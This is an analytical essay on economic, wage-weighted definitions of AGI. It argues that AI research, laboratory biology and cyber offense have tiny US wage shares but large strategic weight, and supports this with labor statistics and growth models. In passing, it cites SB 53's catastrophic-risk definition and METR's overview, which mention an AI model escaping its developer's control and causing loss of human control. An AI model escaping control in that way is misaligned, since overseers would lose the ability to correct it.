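# AI Research, Biology and Cyber Offense in Economic Definitions of AGI: Small Wage Shares and Large Strategic Weight

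## Economic definitions of AGI and the objection to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means an AI system that can match people at nearly all mental work. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. It caught on in the early 2000s, when an AI program typically did one job, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam, and researchers wanted a word for something broader. There is no agreed test for AGI. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner noted in a 2026 essay that serious people had announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away.

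Under an economic definition, a system is AGI when it can do most, or some stated share, of the work that people pay for. Companies, forecasters and economists all use definitions of this kind. The objection is that a field's share of wages is a poor guide to the danger AI could pose in it. AI research, laboratory biology and cyber offense (breaking into other people's computer systems) make up well under one percent of wages, yet most accounts of a sudden leap in AI, or of a disaster that AI helps to cause, involve these fields.

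### What "economically valuable" adds

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on cognitive tasks instead. It calls a system AGI when it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and hearing, taken from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

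Memory storage counts for a tenth of the score because Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight all ten abilities equally. Under the charter's wording, a good memory matters only to the extent that someone pays for work that needs it. The phrase "economically valuable" therefore implies a set of weights determined by the labor market. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation.

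*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what each one counts. Its economic family includes the charter and the surveys that ask experts when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A threshold common in forecasting, AI that could fill more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025 whether or not employers adopt it, also belongs to this family. According to the paper, the best defense of economic definitions is that AGI matters because of its effect on work, so a definition based on work measures what society cares about. The paper's main criticism is that economic value is not a property of minds, since a machine can displace a worker by being cheap, without matching the worker's thinking.

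That criticism is about whether wages measure intelligence. The objection here is about which abilities are dangerous, so it would apply even if wages did measure intelligence.

### From a phrase to a number

To turn "most economically valuable work" into something measurable, start with a list of every occupation in the economy. Work out each one's wage share, meaning the wages paid in it divided by all wages paid. Estimate the fraction of its work that the AI system can do. Multiply the two figures for each occupation, and add up the results:

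S = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ = Σ sᵢcᵢ

Here sᵢ is the wage share of occupation i, cᵢ is the fraction of its work the system can do, and S is the wage-weighted score. The wage shares sum to 1, so S runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose an economy has three occupations, and compare two invented systems, one built for clerical work and one for research.

| Occupation | Wage share | Clerical system can do | Research system can do |
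|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Care work | 39.5% | 30% | 20% |
| AI research | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |
| **Wage-weighted score** | | **59.85%** | **38.4%** |

If "most" means more than half, the clerical system is AGI and the research system is not, although only the research system could take over the development of its own successors. If the clerical system also completely mastered AI research, its score would rise from 59.85% to 60.35%. It would gain as much by improving at office work by less than one percentage point.

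No field can add more to S than its own wage share. If the threshold for AGI is T, a system can therefore meet it with no ability at all in fields whose wage shares add up to 1 − T. At a threshold of 90%, those fields can make up a tenth of all wages, and AI research, biology and cyber offense together make up far less than that.

Only a threshold of 100% removes this slack, and some economists set the bar there. Restrepo (2025), in a chapter on growth after AGI, takes AGI to make all economically valuable work feasible with computing power. Such a system could do AI research by definition, but it could still arrive years after an earlier system had mastered AI research. A strict bar therefore solves one half of the problem and perhaps worsens the other. *Do we already have AGI?* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reads the charter almost as strictly, requiring that an employer would rather hire the AI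 than a person for nearly any job. Todd thought it clear that no system had met that standard.

Published measures are similar to the formula but don't match it exactly. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, mapped more than 13,000 AI tools onto the skills of 923 US occupations and valued the overlap at what those skills earn. They found that existing tools could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wage value, about $1.2 trillion. Computing and technology occupations, where people then used AI most, came to 2.2%. These figures cover only tools on the market in 2025, exclude robots, and do not predict how many jobs will be lost. Chopra and colleagues also warn that weighting by wages hides differences within an occupation, where AI may do some tasks easily and others not at all. The formula's cᵢ hides these differences too, because it averages over all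 the tasks in an occupation.

*GDPval*, OpenAI's own benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses wages at an earlier stage, to choose which occupations to test. It selects the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute over 5% of US GDP. The resulting 44 occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year. Each task is valued at the hours an expert needs to complete it, multiplied by the median hourly wage. An occupation with a small payroll is unlikely to be included in such a test, so its cᵢ tends to go unmeasured as well as being lightly weighted.

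Occupations can also be weighted by headcount instead of wages. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an index that compares the value of AI output with the energy used, gives each sector its share of GDP and then divides that share among occupations by headcount. Sales and management get the largest weights. Dividing by headcount gives a small, highly paid field less weight than dividing by wages would.

Economic definitions of AGI also depend on which year's economy they use. On the forum LessWrong, ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, complained that OpenAI had left this painfully vague. More than half of England's workers were once in agriculture, and machines have since taken over much of that work, but nobody would say that farm machines now do most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot would therefore measure the share after the economy has adjusted. Another user, robo, disagreed,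 arguing that someone from 1800 who learned how little of today's economy goes to mechanized farming would wrongly conclude that the machinery hadn't mattered. Robo would instead use values from before the change. Forecasters mostly do this, fixing the weights at a base year such as 2020 or 2025. This prevents work from losing its weight when AI makes it cheap, but it also locks in whatever the labor market paid for AI research that year.

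### Strategic weight, takeoff, catastrophic risk and thresholds

Strategic weight is how much a capability changes the speed of AI progress or the chance of catastrophe, regardless of how much it earns. In the table above, AI research has a wage share of half a percent, but that figure alone doesn't determine whether its strategic weight is large or small.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from clearly useful to far beyond human ability. Researchers disagree about when it starts and how long it will last. In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured it from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" meant that organizations could profitably make the switch within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson's simulations gave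 a median of about three years. Others use "takeoff" to mean a change in the economy itself. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, for example, follows twelve indicators of explosive growth and in 2026 reported no decisive evidence of takeoff. The objection is about takeoff in ability, which, as Davidson noted, might be explosive even while bottlenecks delay the effect on GDP.

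Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a scale far beyond ordinary accidents and crimes. California's Senate Bill 53, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

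A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess these thresholds, but lets them choose the level.

### The objection in four premises

Stated in full, the objection runs:

1. AI research, laboratory biology and cyber offense have tiny wage shares.
2. These fields drive takeoff and catastrophe.
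3. An AI system's ability in these fields can come apart from its ability in the rest of the economy.
4. Economic definitions of AGI in fact steer forecasts, or the thresholds at which developers and governments act.

Therefore, economic definitions of AGI misdirect decisions about safety.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the fields had large wage shares, the score would reflect them. If they had no special bearing on takeoff or catastrophe, leaving them out would do no harm. If AI ability rose together across all fields, a broad score would still roughly indicate ability in these ones. And if nobody acted on economic definitions, a badly chosen one would matter only as a question of terminology. Each premise also needs a different kind of evidence, so one can test it without settling the others.

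The claim about wages is a matter for labor statistics, with some argument over who counts as an AI researcher or an attacker.

The claim about takeoff and catastrophe is causal and much harder to test. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) predicts that AI doing AI research will become the "determining factor" in the pace of progress within a few years. METR's *AGI* (2025), an overview from a research group that tests AI systems, names the automation of AI research as a possible accelerator and lists biological weapons and cyber offense among the severe risks. It also lists mass persuasion and loss of human control, so an economic score may miss more than the three fields. These statements show what informed people expect, but testing the claim requires models of research progress and trials of what people can do with AI help.

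Toner argues that if AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp to that of a person, systems would have met all the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time. Progress has instead been uneven, as GPT-5's scores in mathematics and memory illustrate, so systems may meet those definitions at widely separated dates. Toner prefers to name a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research, while Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suggests an AI population that could sustain itself without people. But a gap between mathematics and memory does not establish one between AI research and office work, which the objection's premise requires. Davidson modeled research and the wider economy separately, and assumed that cognitive tasks in software and hardware research are somewhat easier to automate than those in the wider economy.

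If AI advances faster in AI research than in the rest of the economy, a warning triggered by the wage-weighted score will come too late. If it advances more slowly there, the warning will come too early and lead to unnecessary caution.

Documents that guide real decisions about AI differ in whether they rely on an economic definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Since the charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, this safety pledge depends on an economic test. Other documents do not use such a test. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI or repeat the pledge, and it lists new pathogens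 and cyberattacks among the dangers to prepare for. SB 53 identifies the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not refer to wages or jobs.

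## How small the wage shares are

The objection's first premise, that the three fields have tiny wage shares, is the easiest of the four to check because the US government publishes pay figures for almost every occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists the number of jobs and the mean annual wage in about 830 occupations as of May 2025. Multiplying the two gives an occupation's wage bill, which is needed to calculate its wage share.

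All occupations had 155,495,730 jobs at a mean wage of $69,770, or about $10.85 trillion in total wages. The listed occupation closest to AI research is "computer and information research scientists", with 37,200 jobs at a mean wage of $153,930, or $5.7 billion. That is about 0.05% of the total. The table shows the same calculation for the occupations nearest to biology and cyber offense.

| Occupation | Field | Jobs | Mean annual wage | Wage bill | Wage share |
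|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | AI research | 37,200 | $153,930 | $5.7 billion | 0.05% |
| Information security analysts | Cyber | 190,650 | $132,510 | $25.3 billion | 0.23% |
| Medical scientists, except epidemiologists | Biology | 172,340 | $116,840 | $20.1 billion | 0.19% |
| Biological scientists, all other | Biology | 55,850 | $106,330 | $5.9 billion | 0.05% |
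| Biochemists and biophysicists | Biology | 33,830 | $129,840 | $4.4 billion | 0.04% |
| Biological technicians | Biology | 69,620 | $61,380 | $4.3 billion | 0.04% |
| Microbiologists | Biology | 18,940 | $97,600 | $1.8 billion | 0.02% |
| **All seven** | | **578,430** | **$116,830** | **$67.6 billion** | **0.62%** |
| All occupations | | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | $10,849 billion | 100% |

Biology accounts for 0.34% of wages, and the three fields together for about 0.6%. Workers in these fields earn about two-thirds more than average, but there are very few of them. Lawyers earn about $140 billion in total, twice as much as all seven occupations combined. The country's 3.4 million registered nurses earn about $345 billion, five times as much as the seven occupations.

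These seven occupations only roughly match the three fields. They include some people whose work has nothing to do with AI research or catastrophic risk, and they leave out some people whose work does, because those people are in other occupations or missing from the survey.

### What the total includes

Weinstock, in *A Comparison of Selected Official Wage Measures*, notes that the US government produces several wage measures, each with its own source data and methods, and that people use "wages" loosely for several kinds of pay. The survey used here omits the self-employed, most of agriculture, household workers, the military and all overtime pay. These omissions make total wages too low, so the three fields' share looks too high.

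Part-time work has the opposite effect. The survey counts a part-time job as one job, but for most occupations it calculates the annual wage by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full working year. A half-time cashier therefore counts as earning a full-time salary, which inflates the total and makes the share of mostly full-time professions look too small. But for the three fields to reach 1%, the true total would have to be about $6.8 trillion, 38% lower than the figure in the table, and part-time hours could hardly explain a gap that large.

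A narrower definition of AGI could raise the seven occupations' share of wages. Many definitions count only cognitive work, which removes most of the pay of construction workers, cooks and drivers from the total. If the total included only management, business and finance, computing and mathematics, engineering, science and law, it would be about $3.9 trillion, and the seven occupations would make up 1.8% of it. That total is probably too narrow, since teaching, sales and office work are largely cognitive too. The share is well under one percent for all work, but it could be between one and two percent for cognitive work alone.

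### Who counts as an AI researcher, and what they earn

The research-scientist category covers all computing research, including the design of computers. Some of its 37,200 jobs therefore have nothing to do with AI, and including them inflates the 0.05% figure.

A larger error comes from counting AI researchers under other occupations. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey handbook, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, employers classify people by the work they do, not their training. An engineer with a doctorate in machine learning who writes code to train models all day may well appear as a software developer. The US has 1,687,890 software developers, who earn about $250 billion, or 2.3% of all wages. Data scientists earn another 0.3%. If all of these developers and data scientists did AI research, the field's wage share would be about 2.7%.

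That is a very loose upper bound, since most developers work on things like payroll systems, websites and phone apps. No published figure shows what fraction work on AI models. If one in twenty did, AI research's share would more than triple, rising by about 0.12 percentage points, but the three fields together would still total only about 0.74%. They would reach 1% only if about one in six US software developers, some 276,000 people, did AI research.

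The survey also misses much of what AI researchers earn. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) Pay Terms*, a glossary for employers filling in the survey, marks stock bonuses, profit-sharing and year-end bonuses "Exclude as pay". This makes little difference for most occupations, but at the leading AI companies, stock can be worth far more than salary.

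Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, cites a Wall Street Journal average of $1.5 million for about 4,000 OpenAI employees in 2025, or about $6 billion in total. Stock awards at this one company were therefore worth more than the combined recorded wages of all computer research scientists in the country. The total is consistent with the company's accounts. Fore puts stock pay at 46.2% of revenue, and Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, gives revenue of $13 billion, which also yields about $6 billion.

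Pay at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is similar. Its share prospectus showed $1.7 billion of employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, as reported in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That is $106,920 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year, more than eight times the mean wage in the research-scientist category.

The category's history also suggests that it misses the boom in AI pay. WageDex's *Computer and Information Research Scientists Salary*, which republishes the government figures, shows the median wage falling from $140,910 in May 2024 to $140,300 in May 2025, and the number of jobs falling from 38,480 to 37,200. Between 2019 and 2025, while AI companies were bidding fiercely for researchers, the median rose by 14.2%, compared with 24.5% for a typical occupation.

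The survey's methods may explain part of this. Each release pools three years of responses, here November 2022 to May 2025, so sudden changes show up slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also estimates staffing and pay at workplaces it did not sample, typically from ten similar ones that responded. If a leading AI company was not sampled, its figures would come from more ordinary technology firms.

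Adding some of the missing pay, $6 billion of stock at OpenAI and $6.8 billion for a full year of Anthropic's compensation at its third-quarter rate, raises AI research from 0.05% to 0.17% of wages and the three fields together from 0.62% to 0.74%. This correction is crude. It counts the companies' lawyers and salespeople as AI researchers, mixes two years, and may count some salaries twice. It also leaves stock pay in every other industry out of the total, but it adds nothing for AI researchers at Google, Meta or any other company. For the three fields to reach 1%, unrecorded pay would have to be about $41 billion a year, enough to give about 27,500 people OpenAI's average stock award. The share may reach 1% if AI companies keep growing, but the two companies with published figures account for less than a third of the $41 billion.

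EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied the shares tied to employees' options and stock units by the $83 offer price in Anthropic's November 2026 IPO. The result is a much larger number, equal to 2.1% of the annual US wage bill, for a company with about 5,300 employees. Adding it to the wage share would be a mistake, because a wage share compares one group's pay with another's for the same year. The $232.5 billion is the value on one day of awards built up over several years, and much of it comes from the rise in the company's share price. It is also the value before subtracting what employees must pay to exercise their options.

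### Cyber offense has no category of its own

Information security analysts mostly protect computer systems, so their 0.23% wage share is mainly pay for defense. The job closest to attacking is penetration tester. Organizations hire penetration testers to break into their own systems and report the weaknesses. *Penetration Testers*, an entry in the federal job database O*NET, describes the work as simulated attacks using "adversary tools and techniques". It has no separate pay or employment figures for these workers, and instead gives those for the catch-all category "computer occupations, all other".

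In May 2025 that category had 435,370 jobs and a wage bill of $53 billion, or 0.49% of the total. Adding all of it would raise the cyber share from 0.23% to 0.72% and the three fields' combined share to 1.1%, but most of the increase would come from people who do unrelated work.

Many attackers don't appear in the survey. It omits military occupations, including soldiers who conduct cyber operations. It also omits self-employed hackers, including those who live on the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws. Its sample comes from state unemployment insurance records, which don't cover criminal groups such as ransomware gangs. Hackers working for foreign governments fall outside US wage data.

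These omissions understate offense, while counting defenders as attackers overstates it. The second error is probably larger, at least within the US. The analysts' $25 billion would pay for about 190,000 full-time attackers at the same salary, and it is hard to believe the country has that many. But this is a guess, because nobody has counted that workforce, and cyber offense is therefore the least certain of the three estimates. The omitted attackers alone would push the combined share to 1% only if there were more than 300,000 of them earning analysts' pay.

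### Most biologists do nothing dangerous

The biology figure is almost certainly too high, because medical scientists account for 55% of it and most of them study ordinary diseases and treatments. The work that matters for catastrophic risk, such as growing dangerous pathogens or altering them to spread more easily, is a small part of laboratory biology, and no occupational category isolates it. Microbiologists are the closest match, but most of them don't do this work either, and their wage bill is $1.8 billion, less than a third of OpenAI's stock awards for 2025.

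The biology share omits some relevant people. The survey lists biology professors under postsecondary teaching, though many also run laboratories. The 50,190 biology professors earn a total of $5.2 billion, and bioengineers and biomedical engineers, who are also omitted, earn another $2.7 billion. Including both groups would raise the biology share from 0.34% to 0.41%, a small change compared with the overcount.

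Technicians are a harder case. They earn about half as much as biochemists, so a wage-weighted score gives a technician's job about half the weight. But experiments need someone who can grow cells and keep samples free of contamination. Counting only scientists would lower the estimate by 0.04 percentage points and leave out much of the practical skill.

### How far the estimate can move

The next table shows how the result depends on who counts, with the total kept at all wages.

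| Who counts | Wage bill | Wage share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer research scientists and microbiologists only | $7.6 billion | 0.07% |
| The seven occupations | $67.6 billion | 0.62% |
| The seven, plus OpenAI's stock awards and a year of Anthropic's pay | $80.4 billion | 0.74% |
| The seven, plus all software developers, data scientists and "computer occupations, all other" | $404 billion | 3.7% |
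| Every computer, mathematical and scientific occupation | $771 billion | 7.1% |

The first row has no figure for cyber offense because none exists. The last row is deliberately far too broad and includes school psychologists, economists and people who reset passwords. The second and third rows have the realistic estimates, and the main doubt about them is how many software developers to count as part of AI research. Someone who thinks AI research draws on a large part of the software industry could reasonably put the combined share at 1% or 2%, but it is very hard to arrive at a figure above 4%.

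These figures are all for the US, whereas definitions such as OpenAI's refer to work in general. AI research probably accounts for an even smaller share of wages worldwide, since the US has an unusually large part of the industry and of its highest salaries.

### Systems A and B

The wage-weighted score adds up the wage shares of the work an AI system can do. A system that could do all the work in the economy except that of the seven occupations would score 99.4%, and one that could do only the work of those seven would score 0.6%.

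Any economic definition with a threshold of 99% or lower therefore counts A as AGI. B falls far short of doing even "most" work, although it could do computing research, run biology experiments and probe computer networks for weaknesses. By this measure, A is about 160 times as capable as B. If jobs were weighted equally instead of by pay, the gap would be wider, because the seven occupations make up only 0.37% of jobs.

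If A learned to do everything computer research scientists do, its score would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, as much as another system would gain by learning 1.7% more of a nurse's job. Measurement error would hide a change that small, because nobody can estimate the fraction of all paid work that an AI system can do to within one percentage point, and an error of one point is larger than B's entire score. In practice, nobody could use a wage-weighted test to distinguish A from a system that does everything.

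A is an odd system, however, because it can write any software that a company would pay a developer to write, yet it cannot do computing research. Much of AI research consists of programming, running experiments and fixing what breaks, so a system with A's programming skills could probably do a good deal of it. The wage share of AI research looks tiny partly because the statistics count the skills it shares with ordinary software work under a much larger occupation.

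We can avoid this problem by moving all the work of software developers, data scientists and the catch-all computer category from A to B. A then scores 96.3% and B scores 3.7%. Moving every computer, mathematical and scientific occupation to B changes the scores to 92.9% and 7.1%. A would then know no programming, biology, chemistry or statistics, but it would still pass the 90% threshold that forecasters often use. If we counted only cognitive work, using the narrow $3.9 trillion total, this last version of A would score 80% and fail that threshold, though it could still do "most" of the work.

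## What a wage share measures and what it leaves out

Economists weight work by what it costs, which is right for many purposes. But the method rests on several assumptions, and most of them fit AI research, biology and cyber offense poorly, so the small wage shares of these fields don't show that they are unimportant.

### Why economists weight by cost

A firm in a competitive market keeps hiring until one more hour of work brings in no more revenue than it costs in wages. If programmers earn $80 an hour and nurses $50, the last hour of programming is worth 1.6 times as much to employers as the last hour of nursing. If everyone in an occupation became 1% more productive, the gain would be worth about 1% of that occupation's total wages.

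Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, extended this reasoning to a whole economy. Economists now call the result Hulten's theorem:

Δ log Y ≈ Σ λᵢ Δ log Aᵢ

Here Y is total output, Aᵢ is the productivity of industry i, and λᵢ is that industry's sales divided by GDP. These weights add up to more than 1 because industries sell to each other. Better steelmaking yields more steel, which yields more cars, so steel's weight reflects more than the small amount that consumers buy directly. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) points out that if only one kind of labor becomes more productive, the right weight is what employers pay for that labor as a share of GDP. A wage share divides the same pay by total wages instead, which makes every figure somewhat larger but doesn't change the ranking of occupations.

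Hulten's theorem holds when markets are competitive, doubling every input doubles output, the supply of labor is fixed, and the changes in productivity are small. Mukoyama gives a short proof in *Hulten's Theorem* (2021). A competitive economy allocates workers as well as an ideal planner would, so moving a few of them to other jobs gains almost nothing, and only the direct effect of the improvement counts. In an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021), David Baqaee explains that this is surprising because the answer seems like it should depend on how easily buyers can find substitutes. ParrotRobot summarized the idea on LessWrong by saying that if a sector is 11% of GDP, the economy is "11% bottlenecked" on it.

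Computer research scientists earn about 0.05% of US wages. If their productivity doubled, output would rise by about 0.035%, which is 0.0005 times the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69). Doubling the productivity of all seven occupations in the three fields would add about 0.43%, compared with 2.2% for registered nurses.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies the same logic to AI as a whole. The gain in productivity is roughly the share of GDP from tasks AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks worth 5% of GDP, the gain would be 0.75%. Acemoglu estimates a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years. AI research is one small group of tasks in this calculation.

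Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report also used the theorem, weighting the time its Claude models save on each task by the task's share of wages. It estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade, far more than Acemoglu's figure. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's figure includes the extra investment that higher productivity would bring. Anthropic left out tasks that rarely appeared in its data, and including them would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year.

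### When a small input is hard to replace

Baqaee and Farhi compare electricity production with Walmart to show where Hulten's theorem fails. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that a given loss of productivity in either should do the same damage. But shoppers who lose Walmart can go to another store, while most businesses can't run without electricity.

The usual way to model this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity, σ, is a number for how easily one input can replace another. For two inputs, with output starting at 1:

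Y = (s·Aʳ + (1 − s)·Bʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

A and B are the amounts of the small input and of everything else, each relative to its starting level, and s is the small input's starting share of costs. The inputs replace each other easily when σ is above 1, and the scarcer input limits output when σ is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = Aˢ·B¹⁻ˢ, cost shares stay constant, and Hulten's theorem is exact for changes of any size.

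The table applies the formula to an input that makes up 0.6% of costs, about the combined wage share of the seven occupations, and holds everything else constant.

| Amount of the small input | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | −0.4% | −0.6% | −2.1% |
| Falls by 90% | −1.4% | −5.1% | −64% |
| Falls by 99% | −2.7% | −37% | −96% |
| Rises 100-fold | +2.8% | +0.6% | +0.2% |

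A shortage of an input that accounts for 0.6% of costs can therefore make the economy lose most of its output. As the input becomes scarce, its price rises sharply. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the input disappears, its share of costs rises from 0.6% to 38%. Baqaee and Farhi proved that this change in share is exactly what Hulten's theorem omits at the next level of approximation. When they accounted for the rise in crude oil's share of spending during the oil shocks of the 1970s, the estimated loss of world output increased from 0.23% to 0.61%.

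The value of σ depends on what is being substituted for what and how long people have to adjust. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that found values well below 1 between the different inputs a business uses, and sometimes close to zero over short periods. Rival firms in the same industry are easier to substitute for each other. Workers can also move between industries. In one of Baqaee and Farhi's examples, with σ at 0.2, letting them do so freely shrinks the correction to Hulten's theorem to a fifth of its size.

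Anthropic tested how much this matters for its own estimate by varying σ between the tasks within each job. At 0.5, the gain of 1.8 points a year fell to between 0.7 and 0.9, and at 1.5 it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6. The tasks within a job may not replace each other. People used Claude for half of a microbiologist's tasks, for example, but not for the hands-on laboratory research that takes up the most time.

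These points support the objection to economic definitions less than they first seem to. AI would make research and hacking more plentiful, and when substitutes are poor, extra supply of a small input is worth even less than its cost share suggests, as the bottom row of the table shows.

Scarcity matters in the opposite case, where AI expands everything except the three fields. Suppose a system like A, which can do all work outside the seven occupations, increases the supply of that work 100-fold. If σ is 1, output rises 97-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises 63-fold, and if σ is 0.2, it rises only 3.6-fold, even though A has a wage-weighted score of 99.4%. But this calculation assumes that the economy needs the seven occupations immediately, as it needs electricity. That may be nearly true of security analysts, since a company under attack can't wait, but it isn't true of AI researchers. If they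 all took a year off, this year's output would probably fall very little, and most of the loss would come later.

### Work that pays off later

Hulten's theorem compares two versions of the same economy at the same moment. Hulten warned in the original paper that this leaves out the investment that higher productivity leads to, which raises output again in later years. The standard method attributed 34% of US growth between 1948 and 1966 to productivity. When Hulten included the investment that productivity had made possible, the figure rose to nearly 64%.

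Research is a more extreme case, since almost all of its benefit comes later. In the second half of a chapter on growth after AGI, Restrepo models scientific work as something that adds nothing to this year's output but raises a productivity level, Z, that multiplies everything the economy produces afterwards:

growth rate of Z = Z^(−β) × (scientific work done)

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, Z is proportional to the amount of research raised to the power 1/β. If β is 3, research makes up 2% of costs, and the amount of research permanently doubles, the static formula gives a gain of 1.4%, while in Restrepo's model productivity is eventually 26% higher than it would have been. These inputs are invented, but the gap is large for any plausible β.

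Wages leave out some of a discovery's future benefits. Baqaee and Farhi note that the theorem also covers next year's goods if they are treated as separate products. An employer who expected to own every future benefit of a discovery would pay for it now, and the large stock awards at AI companies may partly be such payments. But competitors copy good ideas and researchers take them to new jobs, so employers keep only part of the benefit and have no reason to pay for the rest.

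*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main complaint about Acemoglu's estimate. It argues that his paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but dismisses the effect on research in one sentence, and that even a mild change in how research is done could double productivity growth. The complaint about scope is fair, but it doesn't show that the missing effect is large. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research explains less of past growth than people tend to assume.

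The size of the effect depends mostly on how fast research effort can grow. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* uses economist Charles Jones's standard model, in which productivity grows in proportion to the growth of the research workforce. If the number of AI researchers doubled every year, the research workforce would grow by 100% a year instead of about 5%, and productivity would grow 20 times as fast. Restrepo gets a more moderate result by assuming that computing power grows at a steady rate. If it grew by 20% a year and β were 3, output would grow by 20% a year with AI doing only production, and by about 27% with AI also doing science. Growth would be very fast but wouldn't keep accelerating, though that might change if AI research also let the same chips do more work each year.

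### Harm to third parties

For pay to reflect value, prices must also include every cost and benefit, including those that fall on outsiders, which economists call externalities. A penetration tester's fee reflects what the test is worth to the client. A ransomware gang with the same skills causes losses to hospitals and their patients, but wages for hacking skill don't reflect those losses.

Wages reflect some of this harm, because companies pay security analysts $25 billion a year to avoid losing money to attacks. But a company pays only to prevent its own losses, not those of its customers' customers, so the analysts' pay understates the total value of their work.

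The mismatch can be much larger for rare disasters. Microbiologists earn $1.8 billion a year in the US. If misuse of their skills had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, more than five times their pay. Those odds are invented, and the real ones might be much lower. But the wage share, and so a wage-weighted score, would be the same whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, unless employers or governments started paying for prevention.

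A better growth model could estimate the value of research to future productivity and add it to the weights. Harm, however, needs a separate estimate, because a skill can be both useful and dangerous, and combining the two would hide how much there is of each.

### Weights that move

As the case of farming showed, an economic definition needs a base year for its wages. Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, rejects the whole approach for this reason. Once a machine can do a job, Togelius argues, the job becomes less valuable and people find other work, often work nobody could have imagined before. A definition based on valuable work is therefore "relative to a particular time and culture". A language model sent back a thousand years would have little economic use, because most of the work then was plowing, milking and harvesting.

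The CES formula shows how far the weights can move. Suppose office work makes up 60% of wages, AI makes it ten times as plentiful, and σ is 0.5. Office work's share then falls to 13%. A system that can do all office work and nothing else now scores 13% instead of 60%, although its abilities haven't changed. If "most" means more than half, the system counts as AGI by the old weights but not by the new ones.

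Each choice of year has a drawback. Robo, who argued for the older weights in the exchange on LessWrong, worried that AI might make all remote work almost free while manual labor stayed valuable. Under the new weights, that AI might not count as AGI. ParrotRobot replied that the older weights have the opposite problem, since fifty years of ordinary software could gradually automate half of today's tasks without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

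For forecasts, an older base year is probably better, because people can agree on the weights in advance. Recalculating the weights every year is still useful, because a quickly rising share suggests that a field is holding the economy back. In the example where AI multiplies everything except the three fields by 100, those fields' share of costs rises from 0.6% to 38% when σ is 0.5. Baqaee and Farhi found the same pattern in ordinary growth. Industries where productivity rose slowly took up more and more of US spending, which lowered total productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. But the share rises only after the rest of the economy has changed, and it wouldn't rise at all in response to a danger that nobody pays to avoid.

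### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if unlimited economic growth requires that work to grow without limit or become infinitely valuable. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and protecting national security are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, design, customer support and judging court cases are probably supplementary, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics may be too.

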